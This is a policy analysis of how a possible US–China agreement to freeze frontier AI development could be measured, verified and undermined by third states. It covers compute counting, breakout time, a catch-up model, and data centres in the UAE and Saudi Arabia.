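# US–China AI agreements and the rising states left outside them

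## What a US–China limit on AI would measure, and whom it would leave out

Under a US–China limit on artificial intelligence, the two countries with the most advanced AI industries would promise each other to stop or slow the development of more capable systems. Supporters fear that developers in a race will build systems they cannot control, or that one side will gain a military lead the other cannot counter. No such limit exists. The two governments set up a standing dialogue on AI in September 2026, and their announcements so far concern human control of weapons and warnings about accidents.

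A US–China agreement to limit AI would bind only those two countries. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and several European countries are building large data centres of their own. Here, a *third state* is any state outside the agreement, whether it is friendly to Washington, Beijing, both or neither. The *frozen frontier* is the level of AI capability at which the two parties have agreed to stop or slow down. A third state might pass that frontier while the parties hold back, or one of the parties might quietly pass it by developing AI in a third state.

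### Counting compute

Most proposals for a limit start from *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Inspectors can find and count these because only a handful of factories make the advanced chips, and a large data centre can draw as much power as a city. A new training method is harder to find, since it can be written down in a notebook.

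Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the *H100-equivalent*. The H100 is a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. It performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in the kind of arithmetic common in training, and a chip two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The size of a training run then follows from a multiplication:

operations = number of H100-equivalents × 10^15 per second × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

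A hundred thousand H100-equivalents running for 90 days at 40 percent of full speed perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. Counting H100-equivalents leaves out where the chips are and how they are connected. A hundred thousand chips in one building, with fast links between them, can train a single very large model, while the same number spread over twenty sites would struggle to do so, though they could serve customers well.

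A treaty could cap the size of a training run, the number of chips a party holds, or the capability of the finished model. A cap on training runs would let a party keep all its chips, so it could later switch them from serving customers to a forbidden run. A cap on chips would slow cheating but would be expensive for every business that uses AI. A cap on capability comes closest to what the parties fear, but they would first have to agree on tests, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations.

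### Breakout time and the response window

Whatever it caps, a limit has to give each side enough warning if the other cheats. Arms controllers use the term *breakout time* for how long a cheater would need. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear program, for instance, aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. For AI, breakout time is the time a party needs, after deciding to break the limits, to gain a decisive advantage. *Detection time* runs from the start of the advance until others know of it. The *response window* is the time left to act, which is breakout time minus detection time.

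Suppose the parties have frozen training at 10^27 operations, and that a model trained with ten times as many would give its owner a decisive advantage. (Nobody knows where such a threshold lies, so this figure is only illustrative.) One party has a million H100-equivalents serving ordinary customers. If its leaders decide to cheat, engineers might need 60 days to switch the chips to training, and the run would take about 290 days at 40 percent of full speed. Breakout time is therefore about 350 days. Inspectors visit each site every 90 days and need another 30 to confirm a suspicion, so in the worst case the other side learns of the run after 120 days, which leaves a response window of about 230 days.

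Negotiators *calibrate* a limit by choosing terms that keep this window long enough for each government to respond. If each government thinks it would need 200 days to protest, impose sanctions or restart its own program, the terms above are adequate. If the breakout time were shorter than that, the negotiators would have to lower the cap on chips or send inspectors more often. They would also set a notice period for withdrawal, so that a party leaving openly must wait some months before beginning a larger run.

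All these numbers are based on the two parties' capacities at one date, and they go out of date quickly. If the cheating party's stock doubles to two million H100-equivalents, the run takes 145 days, breakout time falls to 205 days and the response window shrinks to 85. More inspection could not restore the original window, because a response window can never be longer than the breakout time. Even if the other side detected the cheating on the first day, it would have only 205 days to respond.

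This calculation does not include third states. Inspectors do not visit a third state and it has no duty to notify anyone, so the parties would have to learn of its progress from satellites, spies and company announcements. Negotiators could still be right to leave it out at the start, because with a hundred thousand H100-equivalents it would need nearly eight years to complete the run in the example. Leaving it out becomes a problem later, as its data centres grow and better methods reach it from abroad. A third state breaks no promise by advancing, so the relevant measure for its program is *catch-up time*, the time it needs to reach the frozen frontier.

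### Where the talks stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). AI entered these contacts partly through the trade talks. On 24 September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during the latest round of trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Both governments therefore referred to the "next" exchange when they announced the results of the Washington summit days later.

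The American and Chinese texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange "by" November. China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in" November. Both described an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel between the two governments for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides also agreed to refer to AI as super intelligence. The Chinese text still calls it AI. This difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but a treaty would need one definition of what it limits, and many researchers reserve "superintelligence"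 for systems far beyond human ability.

Berkowitz also points out that neither side has made clear which incidents would warrant using the channel, or what each would tell the other. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts it consulted thought the working-level arrangements were worthwhile.

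The November exchange was supposed to fill in the details. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been too short in September and that concrete issues would wait until the next round. The account's article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue") sketches a possible agenda, in which the two sides would first define major risks and the kinds of model behaviour that count as a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents each must report, how fast, and what happens if one of them fails to. The article also calls for more countries to be heard. The American plan sounded narrower. On the eve of the trip, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious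 incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Either agenda would be useful groundwork for a limit. Governments cannot freeze the frontier until they agree on what a dangerous capability is and how to test for one. An incident channel does less to shorten detection time than it may seem to, because governments choose what to report through it, and one that had decided to cheat would not use it.

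Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that such systems should not act autonomously in major military operations (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not mention a shared commitment on military use. Neither account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next") still listed the next round as set for November. In the article,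 Gilad Abiri proposes that the talks turn to what developers must do before they release a system. As of early December, it is unclear whether the delegations held their November exchange or what resulted from it.

The two governments have not agreed to cap chips, training runs or the capability of models, and the American side does not appear to be heading towards any caps. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. At the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific economies, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That position would be awkward for third states hoping to be consulted, since only the United States and China take part in the dialogue. The leaders expect to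 meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who holds the world's compute

The case for a two-party agreement rests on how concentrated AI compute has been in the United States and China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues with the research group Epoch AI, catalogued large AI computing clusters. As of March 2025, about 75 percent of the catalogued performance was in the United States and about 15 percent in China, leaving roughly a tenth for all other countries. The catalogue covered only some 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners disclose little. The figures are also well over a year old in a fast-growing field. They support the claim that the two countries held most of the world's compute in early 2025, but they are too rough to rank the countries behind them.

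A state's share of the world's chips can also mislead about the danger from outside an agreement. A frozen frontier is a fixed level of capability, so a state's ability to reach it depends on how many chips it has rather than on its share. A state with two percent of ten million H100-equivalents has 200,000. If the world's stock grows to fifty million and the state keeps its two percent, it has a million, the amount that gave the cheating party in the earlier example a breakout time of under a year.

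It can also be unclear which country a data centre's compute should count towards. Trade statistics record where chips arrive, but a shipment may go on to another country after the chips are assembled into servers. Company accounts show who owns the chips. Satellite photographs show where a data centre stands but not who is renting the machines inside. An American company's data centre near Abu Dhabi adds to the Emirates' total if analysts count by location and to America's if they count by owner. A treaty would need a *counting rule* specifying whether location, owner, operator or user determines whose limit a data centre counts against.

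The largest distortions come from adding announced projects to working ones. Some tables did this in 2025 and ranked the United Arab Emirates second in the world, ahead of China, largely because of plans such as Stargate UAE, a giant campus that was then mostly a construction site. In such a table, a state with 50,000 H100-equivalents running and another 950,000 announced for the end of the decade would have twice the total of a state with 500,000 running and no published plans. Yet if both began the same training run today, the first would take ten times as long.

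Announced chips may not yet exist. They may still need a US export licence, an unbuilt power line, or money that investors have only promised. Governments courting investors also publish their plans early, while others keep theirs quiet, so counting announced chips overstates the first group's capacity relative to the second's. An analysis of an agreement meant to last ten years should still include plans, and announcements give the parties some early warning. Plans should be listed in a separate column, with a date and an estimate of how likely each project is to be finished.

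### Developer, host and supplier

A third state can matter to a two-party agreement in quite different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

A rising state is an *independent developer* when it trains advanced models under its own direction. This takes researchers, data and methods as well as chips, and a government or company willing to spend heavily on a model that the United States and China have agreed not to build. Together these make up the state's *breakout capacity*, its means to pass the frozen frontier if it chose to.

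As a *host*, it provides land, power and buildings for compute that others use. Even with no ambition to build a frontier model, it may offer a party a way round the limit if that party's companies rent machines there that inspectors at home never see. The US government already worries about this without any treaty. AsiaOne reports that in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. A cap that counts only chips on Chinese soil would miss such rentals, but a rule based on who uses the chips can cover them.

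A *supplier* is a state that makes the chips or tools others need. The Netherlands has little compute by American standards, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory those chips use. Suppliers can slow a third state's program by refusing to sell to it, or undo a two-party agreement by selling freely. Neither Washington nor Beijing can assume that they will cooperate.

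One country may have several of these roles. The Emirates host American companies and also fund their own models, so a count of the chips on their territory would not show how many an Emirati developer could use. That number depends on contracts, the terms of American export licences, and whether the host government would seize machines that belong to someone else.

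## How a third state's growth shortens the time to respond

A country that adds chips during a pause can break out of it faster, even if its models have not improved. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates the size of this effect for two countries that have agreed to stop improving their most advanced AI, a leader and a follower six months behind. Gan does not name the countries but takes the main inputs from estimates about the United States and China. Gan's model does not include a third state, but it can be extended to one because a third state would catch up as the follower does, through its own research and by copying.

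### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

*Diffusion* is the spread of methods and models from leading developers to those behind them. It happens when companies publish papers, researchers change jobs or spies steal a model. It also happens through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. According to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

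Gan assumes that the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. If the gap in capability is G, the follower's own research speed is a, and the share that diffusion closes each month is δ, then the follower gains on a halted leader at a speed of a + δG. Diffusion does most of the work while the gap is wide. As the gap narrows there is less left to copy, and over the last stretch the follower depends almost entirely on its own research. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time in months:

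T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and δG/a compares the two sources of progress at the moment the leader stops.

AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses six months for the lead and twelve for the catch-up time. The formula produces both figures only if δG/a is about 3.9 and δ is about 0.132. At those values, diffusion closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 80 percent of the follower's progress at the start. Without diffusion, the follower would need about 30 months to catch up.

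The 80 percent figure is calculated from the two estimates rather than measured, and it changes considerably when they do. If the catch-up time stayed at twelve months, diffusion would account for 94 percent of the follower's progress with a four-month lead, but only 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

### Why the time shrinks while both sides comply

In Gan's pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and each country's compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute (an *elasticity* of one half), so a country needs four times the compute to work twice as fast. A follower that decided to cheat would start with twice its original research speed after 12 months of the pause, and four times after 24. At those speeds, the formula gives catch-up times of about 8.2 and 5.2 months, down from 12 at the start. Gan's full model,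 which also accounts for better AI models speeding up research and uses a δ of 0.106 to fit the same starting point, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same throughout the pause, so a government that watched only the gap would not see that the catch-up time had shortened.

As the catch-up time falls, the two countries have to watch each other more closely. Gan gives each country a score of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other side finds out too late, and 1.0 if the two race openly. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts its program and both race, so a country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 percent. At the start, inspectors have 12 months to catch a cheater, so they need roughly a 3.2 percent chance of detection per month. They need 4.5 percent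 by month 12 and 6.7 percent by month 24.

Monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from cooperating. In the baseline example, this limits monitoring to about 5.6 percent a month, which is enough only while the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter each other, but at least one would rather race than pay for the monitoring required. Plan A, the proposal for a US–China pause that Gan sets out to test, would have to last five years.

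Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. The agreement also ends much sooner if the injured country responds slowly. It holds until month 14.8 if that country needs one month to restart its program after a discovery, and until month 10.9 if it needs two. A response to a third state is likely to be much slower still.

The agreement ends sooner still if the follower has more compute. Gan keeps the six-month lag but lets the follower owe more of its progress to its own research and less to diffusion:

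| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Catch-up time at month 24 (months) | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (baseline) | 0.13 | 12.0 | 5.74 | month 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 3.55 | month 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.60 | month 2.5 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 | 1.71 | never starts |
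| None, with equal compute | 1.00 | 4.4 | 1.22 | never starts |

A follower's own research does not slow as the gap closes, and it grows with every new chip, so a follower that relies on it closes the last part of the gap quickly. A follower with as much compute as the leader would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring at the start as the baseline follower. Halving the cost of monitoring would let an agreement begin even with such a follower outside it.

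### How far to trust month 18.9

The catch-up time shrinks because compute grows, and this result would appear under many assumptions. The date when the agreement ends is much less certain. Gan chose the countries' scores and the monitoring cost for illustration, and writes that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and on strategic control. Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrinks with compute too, the agreement may end at month 12.4. If the leader expects to win 55 percent of the control in an open race rather than half, the follower gains less from the pause, and the date falls to month 10.8.

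The compute inputs are also open to question. In Gan's baseline, the follower's own research equals what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. In the catalogue that Pilz and colleagues compiled in 2025, China had about a fifth as much compute as the United States. If Chinese developers used their compute as productively as American developers do, their research speed would be about 0.45 of the American speed, close to the row in the table where cooperation ends at month 2.5. The catalogue is partial, and export controls and weaker chips could explain some of the difference from Gan's figure. Still, unless Chinese research gets far less out of each chip than American research does, China would need less than a year to catch up.

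The assumed growth of compute errs in the other direction. Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's AI compute grew 2.6 times in a year. With slower growth, the agreement would last longer. Gan reports that it would end at month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months, so the end date is quite sensitive to the growth rate.

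The model also treats overtaking the frozen frontier as decisive in itself. That might be right if a country could use a temporary lead for something like a cyberattack. But in Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the leader, and the leader, after restarting on schedule, is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6.

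Gan's section on limits adds that inspectors in the model never raise false alarms, that the countries cannot renegotiate, and that the agreement does not affect how many chips they buy. Some of these simplifications probably make cooperation look harder than it is, since countries that expect to renew an agreement many times have more reason to keep it. False alarms, however, would make cooperation harder.

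### A state that has promised nothing

The calculations from here on extend Gan's model to a third state. They are not results from the paper, which considers only two countries.

Monitoring deters the follower because, if inspectors catch it cheating, it loses the benefits of the pause and ends up in a race it would rather avoid. A third state has signed nothing, so discovery would not expose it as a cheat or take away any benefit the agreement gave it. The parties could threaten to restart their own programs, but that would only return the third state to the position it was in before the agreement. To deter it, they would need another form of leverage, such as sanctions or access to chips that they could later withdraw. Otherwise, monitoring the third state would only give the parties warning.

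They would also be slower to act on that warning. In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating can restart its program the same day without asking anyone. If the danger comes from a third state, a party that restarts alone breaks its promise to the other party. The two would first have to agree that the intelligence is sound and then settle how far each may advance. One of them might suspect a pretext, particularly if the third state is friendly to the other. They would have some of the same trouble setting up the agreement. AI Futures Project expects Washington and Beijing to have more difficulty agreeing on outside auditors than the US government would have choosing them on its own.

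The time to respond depends on where the third state starts. A state with three times the follower's gap and a quarter of the follower's research speed would need about 30 years to reach the frozen frontier without any copying. If diffusion closes 13 percent of the third state's gap each month, as it does for Gan's follower, it would need only about 29 months.

Diffusion makes such a difference because it closes a percentage of the gap each month rather than a fixed amount. At 13 percent a month, the gap halves roughly every five months, however wide it is. Tripling the follower's gap therefore adds only seven months to its twelve-month catch-up time, and cutting its research speed to a quarter adds another ten months.

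If the third state quadruples its research speed, its catch-up time falls from 29 months to about 19. With an elasticity of one half, that speedup requires sixteen times the research compute, which would take a little under three years if the state's compute grew at the world's recent rate.

If the parties take six months to learn of the third state's program, they have 23 months left to respond in the slower case and 13 in the faster one. If they then need nine months to agree on a response and two to restart their own training, they finish with 12 months to spare in the slower case and two in the faster one. Even a small disagreement about the evidence could use up those two months.

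A third state can also weaken the agreement long before it catches up, by making the parties less confident that the agreement will protect them. In Gan's scoring, most of the value of cooperation comes from each party keeping its half of strategic control. Suppose each party sees a 10 percent chance that a third state will take away its half during a pause, and no such chance if it keeps advancing its own AI. The score for cooperating then falls from 2.5 to 2.32. Cheating becomes more tempting and monitoring less worthwhile, so the agreement ends around month 5 instead of month 18.9. With a 5 percent chance it would end around month 12, and with anything above about 13 percent it would never start. These dates depend on Gan's invented scores, but they suggest that a modest fear of outsiders could do more harm than a change in inspection costs.

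### Would a distant state copy as well as China?

The 29-month figure assumes that the third state absorbs foreign methods as easily as the follower does, which is doubtful. Under the formula, a third state with the same δ and three times the gap would at first advance more than twice as fast as the follower, despite its much weaker research. If that were right, states that far behind would already be closing in quickly.

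A rough correction is possible. Suppose the third state has stayed at three times the follower's gap for some time, so that it has been advancing as fast as the leader. Since it does so little research of its own, nearly all that progress must come from diffusion, and for the numbers to match, its δ has to be about 40 percent of the follower's. It would then need 56 months to reach the frozen frontier. The table shows how the example changes with this assumption:

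| Third state's diffusion rate, relative to the follower's | Catch-up time (months) | Catch-up time with sixteen times the research compute (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 29 | 19 |
| Half | 48 | 29 |
| 40 percent | 56 | 33 |
| A quarter | 77 | 41 |
| None | 355 | 89 |

Halving diffusion roughly cancels the benefit of sixteen times the compute. For Gan's follower, a 10 percent cut in diffusion and a 10 percent cut in its own research each add about 0.6 months. For the third state in the 29-month example, the cut in diffusion adds 2.4 months and the cut in research only 0.8. Protecting the parties' models and methods may therefore delay a distant state more than denying it a few chips would.

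δ might be low because copying a method takes engineers who understand it and chips to test it on, and a state just entering the field may be short of engineers. But published results are easier to absorb. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year. A state friendly to Washington might also hire American researchers more easily than China can, and a freeze could leave some of them looking for work elsewhere.

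The terms of an agreement also affect diffusion. In its plan for a US–China pause, AI Futures Project recommended making all AI research public, partly to help each side verify what the other is doing, but publishing the research would also help every third state catch up.

However, diffusion in Gan's model stops once a state reaches the frozen frontier, because there is nothing better left to copy. To open a lead as large as the one the leader held over the follower, the third state in the example would need almost ten more years at its original research speed, or two and a half with sixteen times the compute. Both figures are too high if better models speed up research, as Gan assumes they do. Even so, they suggest that compute matters most after a state reaches the frontier, because it can get there largely by copying but needs its own research to move past it.

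### What two million H100-equivalents could train

The largest known project in a third state is a campus in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that it will have 253,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2.02 million in January 2028. The chips probably belong to the Emirati company G42, and OpenAI will use them. The calculation here covers only what the chips could do, regardless of who controls them.

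At 40 percent of full speed, 253,000 H100-equivalents perform about 8.7 × 10^24 operations a day, and 2.02 million perform about 7 × 10^25. How long a frontier training run takes depends on which model is used as the benchmark. The largest run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI. Companies no longer disclose these figures, and newer runs are probably larger. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) estimates 1.3 × 10^27 operations for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, and expects about 2 × 10^28 in 2028.

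| Training run | Operations | With 253,000 H100-equivalents | With 2.02 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 57 days | 7 days |
| Largest models of 2026 (estimate) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 149 days | 19 days |
| Largest models of 2028 (projection) | 2 × 10^28 | over 6 years | 286 days |

For comparison, OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). The times in the table assume calculations with 16-bit numbers. They could be half as long with 8-bit numbers, which the same chips process about twice as fast and which major laboratories now widely use for training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Training could also take longer than the table shows, because chips rarely reach their rated speed and a run that fails halfway has to start again from a saved copy.

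The last two rows show how a freeze would help a third state catch up. If development continues, the Abu Dhabi campus would need most of a year in 2028 to train a model matching the largest of the time, and that model would be out of date when it was finished. If the United States and China freeze training at the 2026 level, the same campus could repeat a frontier training run in 19 days. It could make several failed attempts and still succeed within a few months.

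A freeze on chips would also raise the third state's share of the world's compute. The world had some 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If that total grew by a factor of 2.6 each year, it would reach nearly 100 million by January 2028, and the finished campus would hold about 2 percent of it. If everyone else had stopped at 20 million, the campus would hold about 9 percent.

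The campus's larger share of compute matters if the parties restart development, though it does not help the campus reach a fixed frontier. With Gan's elasticity, a program that has 2 percent as much compute as its rivals does research about 14 percent as fast, so they could quickly leave it behind again. With a tenth as much compute, as after a freeze on chips, it works about 32 percent as fast. A freeze on chips would stop the catch-up time between the two parties from shrinking, because that time shrinks as compute grows, but their lead over every state that kept building would shrink. If the parties freeze only the capability of their models and keep adding chips, they keep their advantage over third states but become more dangerous to each other.

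### What a third state would still lack

With two million H100-equivalents, the finished campus could supply the computing power of a leading AI laboratory at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI then used about 1.74 million for all its research, training and service to around a billion users, and that Anthropic had about 1.19 million.

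But the final training run uses only part of a laboratory's compute. Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* puts the company's projected spending on research compute at about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. A 19-day run produces a frontier model only if the developer already knows how to train one. A third state without that knowledge would have to repeat many of those experiments, unless it obtained the results through diffusion.

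Grok 4 shows how much the methods matter. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked other labs' improvements in method.

Data may be less of an obstacle for a third state if the frontier stops advancing. Nesov thinks there is enough text to train the largest models of 2026, but that those of 2028 could use 4.5 times as much as there is. A state trying to match a 2026 model would avoid that shortage. It would still lack the records that established companies can collect from millions of customers, which may help train models to carry out long tasks.

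Staff are probably harder to obtain than data. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, more than the Abu Dhabi campus is due to have in 2028. Many of those chips served advertising and recommendations, but Meta had enough money and chips for a leading laboratory. It was still behind the leading laboratories, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was personally recruiting top researchers with offers of very high pay.

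## Data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Most of the compute planned for the Gulf does not exist yet. As of December 2026, the largest project, in Abu Dhabi, consists of two finished buildings where engineers are still testing the equipment. The chips probably belong to an Emirati company, but an American one is due to use them, so it is unclear whether they add to Emirati or American AI capacity.

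### The Abu Dhabi campus

The project dates from Trump's visit to the Emirates in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt campus, the largest of its kind outside the United States, beginning with a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, heads the consortium. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, controls G42.

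G42 is building the 1-gigawatt cluster, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI. Its first stage is two buildings with a combined 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, G42's data centre company, has finished both and moved on to commissioning, the tests of power, cooling and computers before regular use. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

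Epoch AI expected the first 200 megawatts, with 253,000 H100-equivalents, to be running at the start of December, so its forecast was off by weeks at most. Its projection of 2.02 million H100-equivalents for January 2028 now looks too early. That projection uses satellite photographs no more recent than November 2025 and assumes that work on eight more buildings began around the end of that year, with some starts a few months apart. According to Telecompaper, the builders were only mobilising for the next phase in December 2026. The first two buildings took 18 months from when the land was cleared. If work on the other eight is just starting, the cluster will reach a gigawatt in mid-2028 at the earliest, and probably later.

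### Quotas and licences

The Emirates do not make advanced chips, so the schedule also depends on what Washington lets them buy. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* cites American press reports that the 2025 framework would allow 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until 2027, and perhaps 2030. Most would reportedly go to American companies operating in the country. Epoch AI infers that G42, Oracle or the two together could acquire 100,000 a year for Stargate UAE.

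If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, roughly the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, 100,000 chips provide 250,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects in the first two buildings. The rest of the cluster needs another 1.77 million H100-equivalents. To supply that by January 2028 at the same yearly rate, each chip would have to match about 16 H100s, so the cluster probably depends on a larger chip allowance.

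The US granted export licences more slowly than the headline figures suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, the Saudi state's AI company. Each approval covers up to about 88,000 H100-equivalents, a third of what the first two Abu Dhabi buildings are due to hold. In a statement carried by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 said it would run its chips under a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of technical and compliance controls.

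In July 2026 the department went much further. Its new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced AI chips without a licence. It gives the same treatment to eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 also qualify, but only until 6 April 2027, after which they must apply again unless they have become American companies. The rule doesn't set a yearly number of chips for any of these recipients, but the final recipient and every end user of a shipment must be on the approved list.

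Epoch AI projects that seven-eighths of Stargate UAE's compute will arrive after the April date. If Washington let the permission lapse, G42 could not buy those chips without a licence, though OpenAI and Oracle still could. The Emirati government's own permission has no expiry date. It does not cover state-owned companies or contractors, so a ministry could not lawfully pass chips to G42, but it could fill its own data centre with them.

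### War damage and electricity

The Iran war began with American and Israeli strikes in February 2026. Reuters reports that Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of the site, which was not publicly known at the time. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

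Emirati officials have since been rethinking the campus. Stargate UAE is to go ahead with some added protection, but several of Reuters' sources expect the other four gigawatts to be spread across a network of sites around the country. Some halls may be built underground, and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close the officials were to a final plan. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

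Dispersing the compute would make it less useful for a single very large training run and harder to count. Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres partly from satellite photographs of buildings and cooling equipment, and analysts could measure much less of a hall inside a mountain. Dispersing or burying data centres to protect them from Iranian missiles could therefore make Washington or Beijing slower to notice a forbidden training run.

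Electricity supply is a bigger constraint on the full campus than on its first stage. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now. Five gigawatts running all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, which implies national demand of about 175 terawatt-hours. Stargate UAE alone would add about 5 percent to that demand, and its two finished buildings 1 percent. A grid can absorb increases of that size in a year or two. Supplying the full campus would require new power stations, which would also be within range of Iranian missiles.

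### Humain and the Saudi plans

Saudi Arabia has less confirmed compute than the UAE, though its plans are as large. Its Public Investment Fund owns Humain. In August 2026 AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that systems built on AMD's MI355X chips were live in the kingdom and serving Humain's customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). This is the best evidence of working capacity in the kingdom, but the size of that capacity is unclear. Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, reported that month that Amazon's Saudi cloud region was also nearly ready to launch.

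Humain's next addition is up to 84 megawatts under an October agreement with Nvidia. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives Humain's estimate of 27,000 chips, with Blackwell Ultra models from the last quarter of 2026 and the newer Vera Rubin in 2027. If all were Blackwell Ultra, they would equal about 68,000 H100-equivalents, and the Rubin chips will raise that total. An American customer that Humain has not named is to take 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

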